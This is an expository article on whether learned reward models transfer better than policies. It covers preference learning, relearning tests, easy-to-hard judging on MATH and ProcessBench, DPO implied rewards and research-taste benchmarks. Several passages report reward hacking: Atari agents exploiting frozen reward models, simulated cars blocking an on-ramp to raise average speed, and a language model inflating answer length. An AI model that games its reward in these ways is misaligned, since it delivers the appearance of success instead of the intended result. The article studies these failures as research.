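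The experiment doesn't show that the reward generalized worse than the policy, because Luo and colleagues used Robometer without adapting it to their scene but tested the policy in the same drawer layout where it had practised. They also didn't test a policy that had learned to follow instructions from the same recordings as Robometer, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a policy would confuse the drawers just as often.

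## Learned rewards that failed to train a second policy

It is not very surprising that Robometer confused the drawers, since its training data did not include the cabinet used in that experiment. But several other learned rewards failed even in the environment where they were fitted, which should have made them more reliable. Each was fitted to the behaviour of a policy that did its task well there, and failed when researchers trained a second policy on it.

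### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most of these rewards came from preference-based learning, in which the policy and its reward improve together. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used it to train agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. A first policy learns from human demonstrations, and then four steps repeat:

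1. The current policy plays the game, and the system stores the recordings.
2. The system cuts out pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and an annotator picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's output for a while and then plays again.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$, the model's probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is

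$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}$$

Totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73%, and totals of 5 and 2 give 95%. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the choices the annotator made.

The formula uses only the differences between compared clips. Once the policy plays well, most new pairs contain two good clips, and comparing them gives no information about how to score bad ones.

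### More training for the first policy, worse results for the next

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that this policy can behave correctly even if the reward is wrong. They use a stricter test called relearning, in which they freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from a random start, and measure that policy by the true reward.

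Relearning uses a learned reward to train a new policy in the same environment. The original policy's score doesn't change there, so relearning doesn't compare how well rewards and policies transfer. But a reward that can't train a new policy to behave correctly in the original environment is unlikely to do so in a different one.

The main experiment used the Half-Cheetah, whose true reward was its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A simulated annotator made 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first policy trained between rounds, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They learned ten rewards for each training length and trained five new policies on each reward, using the same algorithm and settings as the first.

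More training raised the first policy's true score but lowered the scores of the new policies. An engineer who picked the reward whose first policy scored best would therefore have picked a bad one for training new policies. Similarly, in the 2024 tests of AIRL, the SAC version imitated the expert better but produced the less transferable reward. McKinney and colleagues also used SAC, so their result may partly depend on that algorithm.

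They suggest that the reward model may have overfitted to good running and so given poor guidance to a policy just starting to learn. In an example run with 8 million steps, most clips had high true rewards, while a run with 1 million steps produced clips of every quality. The longer run's data still included the early, clumsy clips, but good ones vastly outnumbered them.

This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment did not vary the mix of clips separately. In a small grid world, training the first policy for longer did not noticeably hurt new policies, even though the learned reward moved further from the true reward on a measure that ignores potential shaping and scale.

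A similar problem spoiled GAIL's final classifiers on the Half-Cheetah. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this problem in language models trained against a classifier.

### False rewards in an unvisited room

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows how missing data can mislead a new policy. A 20-by-20 grid contains two rooms joined by a gap in the wall, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy usually stays there, so few comparisons involve the outer room. With so little data, the reward model's outputs for the outer room are mostly unreliable, and some can be higher than any reward in the inner room.

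Across 20 runs, some new policies did much better than the first policies, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. McKinney and colleagues then replaced the single reward model with an ensemble of five networks. Each network trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their rescaled outputs. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as the first policy in the same run.

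Averaging helps because the networks' outputs agree where they have data but differ elsewhere. If their errors were independent and equally large, averaging five networks would shrink the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. A false peak in the outer room is then less likely to exceed the true reward in the inner one. The ensemble hardly changed the first policies' scores, so the usual evaluation would not have shown its benefit.

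The two-room test was harsher than the Half-Cheetah test. The first policy learned by trial and error, but McKinney and colleagues calculated the new one from a complete map of the grid. This calculation accounts for every false peak in the learned reward, including those an ordinary learner might never reach. The researchers also warn that ensembles may not fix relearning failures in larger tasks.

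### Atari agents that found loopholes

Ibarz and colleagues had already tried relearning in Atari, in the experiment that produced the collapsing game scores mentioned near the start. For each game, they trained a new agent with the reward model from their most successful run. The new agent had a fully trained reward from its first step, which should have made learning easier, but it did not score significantly better in any game than agents trained in the loop. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse because it found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

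A program had made the comparisons using the true game score, so bad labels did not cause the failure. The reward models also took only the screen as input, not the action. The same kind of restriction had helped AIRL. It keeps the reward from attaching value to actions, but it can't supply data about situations the first policy never reached.

Ibarz and colleagues included these three games because they are hard to explore, and the first policies relied on demonstrations to play them well. The recordings may therefore have covered only a small part of each game, near the demonstrators' routes. That would fit the explanation from the two-room grid, but the Atari experiment did not test it.

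The annotator could correct such errors while the reward model was still being trained alongside the policy. When the policy began to exploit a loophole, clips of that behaviour appeared in the comparisons, the annotator rejected them, and the reward model learned to score the behaviour lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Much of the knowledge of the goal therefore stayed with the annotator, who supplied it as needed. People did the same when they corrected robot goal classifiers during training.

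### Wrong features that still gave good behaviour

A reward can also be badly wrong and still train a good policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for signs of this in reward models. They fitted the models directly to the true reward on recordings of an expert, which is easier than learning from comparisons.

In one grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which could be in either of two corners. The reward model appeared to learn to output 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. This rule matches the true reward during training because the agent hides the only block by standing on it. Michaud and colleagues edited the images to test which rule the model had learned. When they deleted the goal block, the model's output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they added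 a second block, the output was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

Michaud and colleagues then put goal blocks in both corners and trained new policies there. The learned reward was now about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative the rest of the time. These values were wrong, but reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, and the new policies did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. They describe how this could fail if the environment also contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn no true reward.

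In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model mainly used the score display. In Breakout it used the position of the ball, because the displayed score there changes one step too late to be useful. Michaud and colleagues also trained policies with the display removed, using reward models fitted with the display present. The table gives the resulting game scores:

| Game | Score display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
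|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Visible | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |

Without the display, Seaquest's learned reward became very noisy, yet the policy trained on it reached 58% of the score achieved with the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was visible. Removing the display therefore hurt the learned reward less than its noisy outputs suggest. But the learned rewards were poor substitutes for the true ones even in the original games. The experiment also didn't test policies trained in the original games on the altered ones, so it can't show whether a policy would have transferred better.

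### Optimizing a language model against a fixed reward

In experiments with language models, researchers can measure how the true score changes as optimization continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This model labelled pairs of answers from a starting policy trained to imitate human-written answers. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on these labels and kept those models fixed.

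Gao and colleagues optimized against them in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They measured how far the behaviour had moved from the starting policy by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence used in the drawer experiment. The gold score first rose and then fell, following the fitted curves

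$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The starting policy's average score is set to zero, $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping points:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

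The curves return to zero at twice the distance of their peak for best-of-$n$, and at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance for reinforcement learning. A policy optimized beyond that point does worse than the imitation policy it started from.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at nearly the same distance. Penalizing the KL divergence during training did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

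Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, this ceiling no longer rises with further optimization, and more data raise it very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%.

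The model assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to the quality of the others, so comparisons provide no information about answers that nobody compared, and its reward does not generalize to new answers at all. Its predicted pattern nevertheless closely fitted experiments with real reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Real reward models may still generalize, since that could change the constants without changing the shape of the curve. But a policy's improvement under a reward model is not by itself evidence that the reward model generalizes.

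### When the imitation policy was better than its successor

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) describe a case where a frozen reward made an imitation policy worse. They trained a small language model on 4,000 answers that a stronger model had written for adults or children. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 79.0% of the time.

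Next they trained a simple classifier to tell the stronger model's answers from the small model's and used its output as a reward. The classifier had eight inputs, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness and the length of the answer. In one version they froze it after the first fit, and in the other they kept refitting it to the policy's recent answers. These are the win rates after further training from the imitation policy:

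| Inputs to the classifier | Frozen | Refitted during training |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

With all eight inputs, the frozen reward favoured long answers. The policy's average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the answers it was meant to imitate averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored the stronger model's answer above the policy's in only about 8% of pairs.

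Without length as an input, the frozen reward did nearly as well as the refitted one, so refitting helped mainly by closing the loophole that length created. Each result comes from a single AI judge, and the stated uncertainty does not cover differences between training runs.

This differs from relearning because Wiliński and colleagues froze the reward after its first fit, rather than after training it alongside a policy. It is still unknown whether the final refitted classifier could have trained a new model.

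Refitting a reward may make it more specific to one policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved summaries and chatbot answers. But because the weighting prioritises accuracy on the current policy's answers, the reward model may be less accurate for a new policy that answers quite differently.

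### Repaired rewards that trained new policies

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ran a relearning test in reply to McKinney and colleagues, with better results. They start from a reward that a person has written and learn only a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In one traffic simulation, the hand-written reward was average speed. Self-driving cars trained on it blocked a motorway on-ramp so that no other cars could merge and slow them down.

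To find such errors, the method compares recordings of a policy trained on the current reward with recordings of a reference policy, such as one cloned from a few human drivers. When the written reward already ranks two recordings correctly, training keeps the correction $g$ close to zero. When it ranks them wrongly, training tends to lower the worse recording's score rather than raise the better one's.

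Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards in the traffic simulation and in simulations of insulin treatment and pandemic restrictions. With three random seeds per task, the new policies came close to the best achievable true reward in all three. When the new policies were trained for longer than the policies used during the repair, performance held up in traffic and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The researchers therefore advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used.

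The hand-written part of the reward may explain much of the success. It applies the same rule in situations that no policy has visited, where a network trained from scratch would have to extrapolate. The preference for corrections that lower the reward should also remove falsely high rewards instead of creating them. The retraining test did not include rewards learned from scratch in the same tasks, so it can't show how much the repair method contributed.

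*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes tests in which the reward model was frozen after an early phase while the policy kept learning. This worked where the early data had captured the true reward. In a tomato-watering grid world, however, the policy's apparent reward rose well above the achievable maximum while its real performance fell.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers the reward from demonstrations at the final stage and only then uses it for control, instead of training a reward and a policy together. Its results were the best or close to the best in most of the point maze and simulated kitchen settings.

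### Guidance for one policy

McKinney and colleagues conclude from their failures that a method whose reward can't train a new policy is at most a way of learning a policy, with the reward serving as a training aid. This makes sense because the last version of the reward only has to maintain the behavior of a policy that has already learned from many earlier versions.

A learned reward can be enough to guide a policy that already behaves almost as intended, but fail to train one that starts far from that behaviour.

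A failed relearning test doesn't always mean that the reward describes the wrong goal, however. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a very slow teacher. A policy learns from differences in reward between the answers it is likely to give, so it learns little if their scores are nearly equal. The training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

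$$\big(\text{average variance of the reward over the starting policy's answers}\big)^{-1/3}$$

which means that a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can clearly separate one language model's answers while giving another model's answers almost identical scores.

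We can tell the two kinds of failure apart by checking how much learned reward the new policy earns. In the three Atari games, this reward rose while the game score fell, so the reward models did reward the wrong behaviour. If a new policy earns less learned reward than the first one did, it may have failed to learn. The true scores that McKinney and colleagues report for the Half-Cheetah fit either explanation.

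*FMP* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, explains that classifiers trained alongside a policy to reward natural-looking movement normally have to be retrained for every new policy. Newer methods instead train a model on recorded motion first, then freeze it and reuse it for different tasks.

A reward trained together with a policy can still transfer. AIRL's state-only reward, for example, was used to train new policies even in a changed maze. But the first policy's success is no evidence that the reward captures the goal. For many rewards learned this way, the policy may reflect what the annotator wanted more completely than the reward does.

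## Language models: whether judging generalizes further than answering

A language model that answers questions is a policy, and a second model that scores the answers is a reward model. Their environment changes when the questions get harder or switch to another subject or language.

The original argument for rewards applied when the dynamics changed and the goal stayed fixed. For a language model that only writes text, the dynamics never change, because writing a word always adds that word to the text, so the argument gives no reason to expect an advantage. People who expect reward models to transfer further argue instead that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

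### Why judging might transfer further

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes most people a while, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018 that many tasks are similarly easier to check than to solve. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea by proposing that people could train a judge on problems they can mark reliably, then use it to supervise a policy on problems too hard for them to mark.

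For this to work, judging must be easier than answering and must also stay accurate as problems get harder. A judge might grade solutions to easy problems almost perfectly but do no better than chance on hard ones. Its accuracy might carry over if long solutions consist of short steps that it can check one at a time, and if a sign error in an olympiad solution looks much like a sign error in homework.

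### Learning from the easier levels of MATH

Sun and colleagues used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. They trained answering models on worked solutions from levels 1 to 3 and trained reward models to mark each step of such solutions as right or wrong. Then they tested both on 500 problems from all five levels. All the models started from Llemma, a language model for mathematics with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

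They first used the reward model for weighted voting. The answering model writes many solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each solution $s_i$, and the answer with the highest total score wins:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} R(s_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer in solution $s_i$, and $R$ multiplies the scores of that solution's steps. Suppose the problem is to find the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Three solutions fail to convert feet to inches and answer 6, while two correctly answer 864. A majority vote picks 6. If the reward model gives the faulty solutions 0.2 each and the correct ones 0.7 each, 864 wins with a total score of 1.4 to 0.6.

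With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B model reached 52.5% this way. Majority voting reached 46.0%, though with only 256 solutions.

The second use was reinforcement learning. A 7B model practised on problems from all five levels, with the reward model as the only source of reward on the hard ones, and its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%. The best earlier result from reinforcement learning, with training on all levels, was 33.0%. (Leading models have since outgrown MATH.)

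Weighted voting beat majority voting by a wider margin on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. Sun and colleagues concluded from this that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do.

### The answering models had lost very little

The trouble with that conclusion is in their own results for the answering models. These are the accuracies on all 500 test problems when each model writes a single solution:

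| Answering model | Source of worked solutions | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 7B | MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34B | PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 34B | MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% |

The largest loss is 3.2 percentage points. On levels 4 and 5 alone, the 7B models trained on easy problems scored slightly higher than those trained on all problems (12.2% against 9.9% for PRM800K, and 14.9% against 13.7% for MetaMath). The gaps are only six and three problems out of 262, so they may well be due to chance. Still, a model that loses nothing when hard problems are left out of its training has generalized from easy to hard about as well as one could hope. It failed most hard problems because they were hard, and training on such problems would not have helped.

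Nor does the wider margin on hard problems show that the judge transferred well. How much a judge adds depends on how often it has a real choice to make. Suppose a model writes two solutions, each correct with probability $p$, and the judge picks the right one with probability $q$ whenever exactly one is correct. Compared with picking at random, the judge adds

$$2p(1-p)\big(q - \tfrac12\big)$$

A judge can add more on harder problems even if it is less accurate on them. If the model solves 90% of easy problems and the judge picks correctly 80% of the time, the judge adds 5.4 points. If the model solves half of the harder problems and the judge picks correctly 70% of the time, the judge adds 10 points.

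After reinforcement learning, the 7B model solved 26 more problems, but 23 of those were from levels 1 to 3. On levels 4 and 5, it went from 39 solved problems to 42. Training on easy problems alone, with a program checking the final answers and no learned reward, had already brought that number to 40.

With a different training algorithm, practising on hard problems led to worse results on them. A model that practised only on easy problems solved 42 of the hard ones, while a model that also practised on hard problems, guided there only by the learned reward, solved 28. Sun and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 further problems from all five levels, so the answers to some hard problems influenced the results.

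Their experiment with programming problems supports the reward model better. They trained it only on introductory problems and had it choose one of 16 programs for each test problem. A fair measure of such a judge is the share of the available improvement that it captures, where 0% means doing no better than a random pick and 100% means finding a correct program whenever there is one:

$$\frac{\text{judge's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{any of the 16 correct} - \text{random pick}}$$

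The 34B and 7B judges kept their ability to choose correct programs on harder problems. On introductory problems, the 34B judge picked a correct program 30.0% of the time, compared with about 19.0% for a random pick. At least one program was correct for 44.0% of the problems, so the judge achieved 44% of the possible improvement over random picking. On the harder interview problems, it achieved 42%. The 7B judge's share rose from 29% on introductory problems to 44% on interview problems.

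But the models that wrote the programs also generalized from easy problems to harder ones. The 34B model trained only on introductory problems solved 6.0% of the interview problems in one attempt, and the one trained on all levels solved 5.0%. In both mathematics and programming, answering transferred from easy to hard problems with little or no loss, so judging had almost no room to generalize better.

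### Ten easy examples

Llemma was not an exception. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested answering models on four sets of questions, from primary-school science to college mathematics and physics. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

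All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, measured after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and with no training examples. If a model gets 50% with no examples, 60% after training on hard questions and 59% after training on easy ones, the easy training has recovered 90% of the gap.

Llama-2 70B usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap under each of six human measures of difficulty. It often needed only eight or ten easy examples in its prompt. It recovered less when the examples were very easy. On college questions, it recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

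Hase and colleagues suspect that the examples prompt the model to use knowledge from its original training rather than teach it new skills, and that this prompting works much the same way for easy and hard questions. They could not rule out that the original training data contained some of the test questions.

This is good evidence against the idea that answering models need hard training data, but it is less clearly evidence about answering, because some of what Hase and colleagues measured is judging. In three of the four sets, the model only has to choose among given options or between yes and no. One of the training methods scores each option as $w^\top z$, where $z$ is the model's internal representation of the question together with that option, and selects the option with the highest score. A reward model works the same way.

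In the fourth set, GSM8K, the model has to write out solutions to school word problems. Prompting with easy examples worked well here too, but fine-tuning on easy problems, which changes the model's weights, transferred less well to hard problems than it did on the other sets.

### Step-level judges on olympiad problems

Sun and colleagues mostly measured their judges by the answers those judges helped to select. *ProcessBench*, published by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues at the end of 2024, tests judging directly. It contains 3,400 written solutions to mathematics problems, in which experts marked the first wrong step, if any. A judge has to find that step or report that there is none. The benchmark uses an F1 score, as the tests of robot evaluators did, but this one combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and a judge that approves everything gets zero.

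Zheng and colleagues found that most step-level reward models of the time failed to generalize beyond GSM8K and MATH. General-purpose models with a prompt asking them to criticize the solution often did better. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, later compared a larger group of judges on this benchmark, including one of their own, FARE-8B. The problems get harder from left to right:

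| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B reward model | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
| FARE-8B | 68.5 | 67.7 | 59.9 | 58.1 |

The Skywork judge scored slightly higher than the PRM800K judge and FARE-8B on school problems, but less than half as high as either of them on the hardest problems. The judges differ in more than one way, but people marked the individual steps in PRM800K, while an automatic procedure produced Math-Shepherd's labels. A judge that learned from people's marks may have had less opportunity to learn shortcuts that only work on easy problems.

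These falling scores refute the strong version of the claim, that a judge that works on easy problems can be trusted on hard ones. They don't show that judging transfers worse than answering, because answering also gets worse on harder problems. The 7B answering model trained on MetaMath fell from 44.1% on levels 1 to 3 to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5. Measuring how much of a judge's drop comes from its easy training data would require comparing it with the same judge trained on olympiad problems, as Sun and colleagues did for their answering models.

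### Judges in a subject they were not trained for

Xu and colleagues also tested judges on benchmarks covering other subjects. When2Call covers whether and how an AI system should use a software tool, such as a calendar or a search engine. A judge gets credit there only if it picks the better response in both orders of presentation, so guessing scores 25%. RM-Bench covers more common subjects and does not require the judge to be right in both orders.

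| Judge | RM-Bench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-14B | 79.6% | 19.9% |
| RM-R1-32B | 81.5% | 23.9% |
| CompassJudger-32B | 80.1% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training as a judge | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| FARE-8B | 79.2% | 80.3% |

On RM-Bench, the five models scored within about two points of one another. On tool use, two of them did no better than guessing, and a general-purpose model not specially trained as a judge beat three specialized ones. FARE-8B did well on both, but its training data included tool-use examples, which Xu and colleagues had made by inserting errors into correct commands. Its high tool-use score is therefore evidence that judges can learn to evaluate tool use, but not that training on other subjects transfers to it.

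Like the robot reward models that handled familiar tasks and failed on towels, these judges worked on the kinds of cases their training data covered. The benchmarks score only judges, so we can't tell from them whether a policy trained on the same data would have lost less performance.

### The reward implied by a policy

A more even comparison takes advantage of the fact that a policy can itself serve as a judge. In the drawer experiment, the best policy under a KL penalty had the form $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, written here for an answer $y$ to a question $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this formula for the reward:

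$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Read in this direction, the formula gives every answer an implied reward under any policy $\pi$. The reward is high if training has made the answer much more likely than it was under the starting policy $\pi_0$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to a question, so it cancels out of any comparison between two answers.

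Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

and training adjusts the policy directly to make the annotators' actual choices more probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the first answer 100 times likelier and the second 100 times less likely gives a difference of about 0.92 and a preference probability of 72%. No separate reward model is necessary.

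A separate reward model can learn from the same comparisons, starting from the same language model and using the same loss. It computes the reward as $w^\top h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is its internal representation of the finished answer. The two judges then differ only in how they compute the reward.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*. The separate reward model and the implied reward fitted the training data about equally well. On test data that differed from the training data, the implied reward was less accurate by 3% on average over five settings, and by 7% in the worst one. This favours the separate reward model, but by much less than the old claim implies.

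Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to wording. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, in units called tokens, so its implied reward is a sum over them:

$$\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Training can raise this sum only by making particular tokens likelier in particular places. If annotators prefer "The surface area is 864 square inches", training raises the probability of those words in that order. Nothing guarantees that "That comes to 864" also becomes likelier, and it may even become less likely. A separate reward model adjusts $w$ and $h$ instead. Language models tend to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, so a higher score for one wording usually raises the score of the other.

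Their experiments fit this account. The implied reward was less reliable than the separate one when the researchers reworded or translated the answers, but it did about as well or better when the subject changed. So a separate reward model has an advantage only in new environments where familiar content appears in unfamiliar words.

Razin, Lin and colleagues also tested whether the implied reward does worse because the same model has to produce answers, which is harder than judging them. They used a puzzle in which checking a route through a network is easy but finding one is hard. The implied reward learned to recognize correct routes even though the model could not produce them, so the difficulty of producing answers did not prevent it from judging them well.

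Both studies compare two judges, so they don't measure how well the DPO policy answers questions in the new settings. A policy could write good answers and still misjudge an oddly worded answer that it would never write.

### One reward for several languages

Translation changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning, so a separate reward model should still work well across languages. Zhaofeng Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this on summaries and open-ended conversation in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained a reward model on human preferences in one language, then used it to improve a policy in another language for which the reward model had no preference data. Human judges preferred the policy's new answers to its answers before this training, in some cases more than 70% of the time.

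Sometimes a reward model trained in a different language even produced a better policy than one trained in the policy's own language, possibly because reward models learn superficial patterns from their training language, such as giving higher scores to certain phrases. A policy can exploit these patterns in that language, but they have little effect in another. If so, changing the language removed some of the reward model's faults and kept what was useful.

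This experiment most resembles the original claim of all those with language models, because people state what they want in one environment and a policy learns how to do it in another. It also tested the transferred reward under optimization pressure by training policies against it, and human judges confirmed the result.

The baseline, however, was a policy without any preference training. Both the reward model and the policy started from models already trained on text in many languages, so a policy trained on English preferences might also have improved its answers in German. We can't tell from the 70% figure whether the reward model or such a policy would have transferred better. The method is useful either way, because preference data is expensive to collect in every language.

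### Choosing between research proposals

Judging can be harder than answering when there is no objective check, as when a judge has to decide whether a piece of research is worth doing. This differs from checking a calculation, where whether a step is wrong doesn't depend on who checks it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher gave scores at least two points apart and felt strongly confident. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

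The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with the 77% that Baig and colleagues estimate for other researchers. The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce, about 10 points either side of 50% for 92 pairs. Fable 5 was only at the edge of that range, and the true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Extra thinking helped Fable 5, whose accuracy was 48% at its lowest effort setting.

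Some of the errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

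Newer models were not reliably better. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 came out after Fable 5, but both scored within the range expected from guessing, so general progress in language models does not seem to improve this kind of judgment automatically.

The human figure of 77% comes after discussion, revision and the removal of doubtful cases, and the models had no discussion to learn from. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. In a comment on the *TASTE* announcement, one reader doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, not whether they were right, because there is no independent record of which proposals led to good research.

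### Designing experiments and choosing questions

The same generation of models does much better at some of the work itself. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate program did the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's attempt with an estimated 2.3 times less computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

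Current models may do better at research than at judging it because doing research gives them feedback. The models that Sherburn tested could run an experiment, read the result and try something else. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, AI agents that each try to correct one fault in a language model, also work this way. Each agent proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes and uses the scores on safety benchmarks to improve the method over many rounds. A judge in TASTE has to forecast what a project would be worth without trying anything. Models are also weak at producing ideas without such feedback. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models fell well short in both the literature they cited and the ideas they proposed. Hall and Myers found the same divide in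 political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026). The newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading researcher, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

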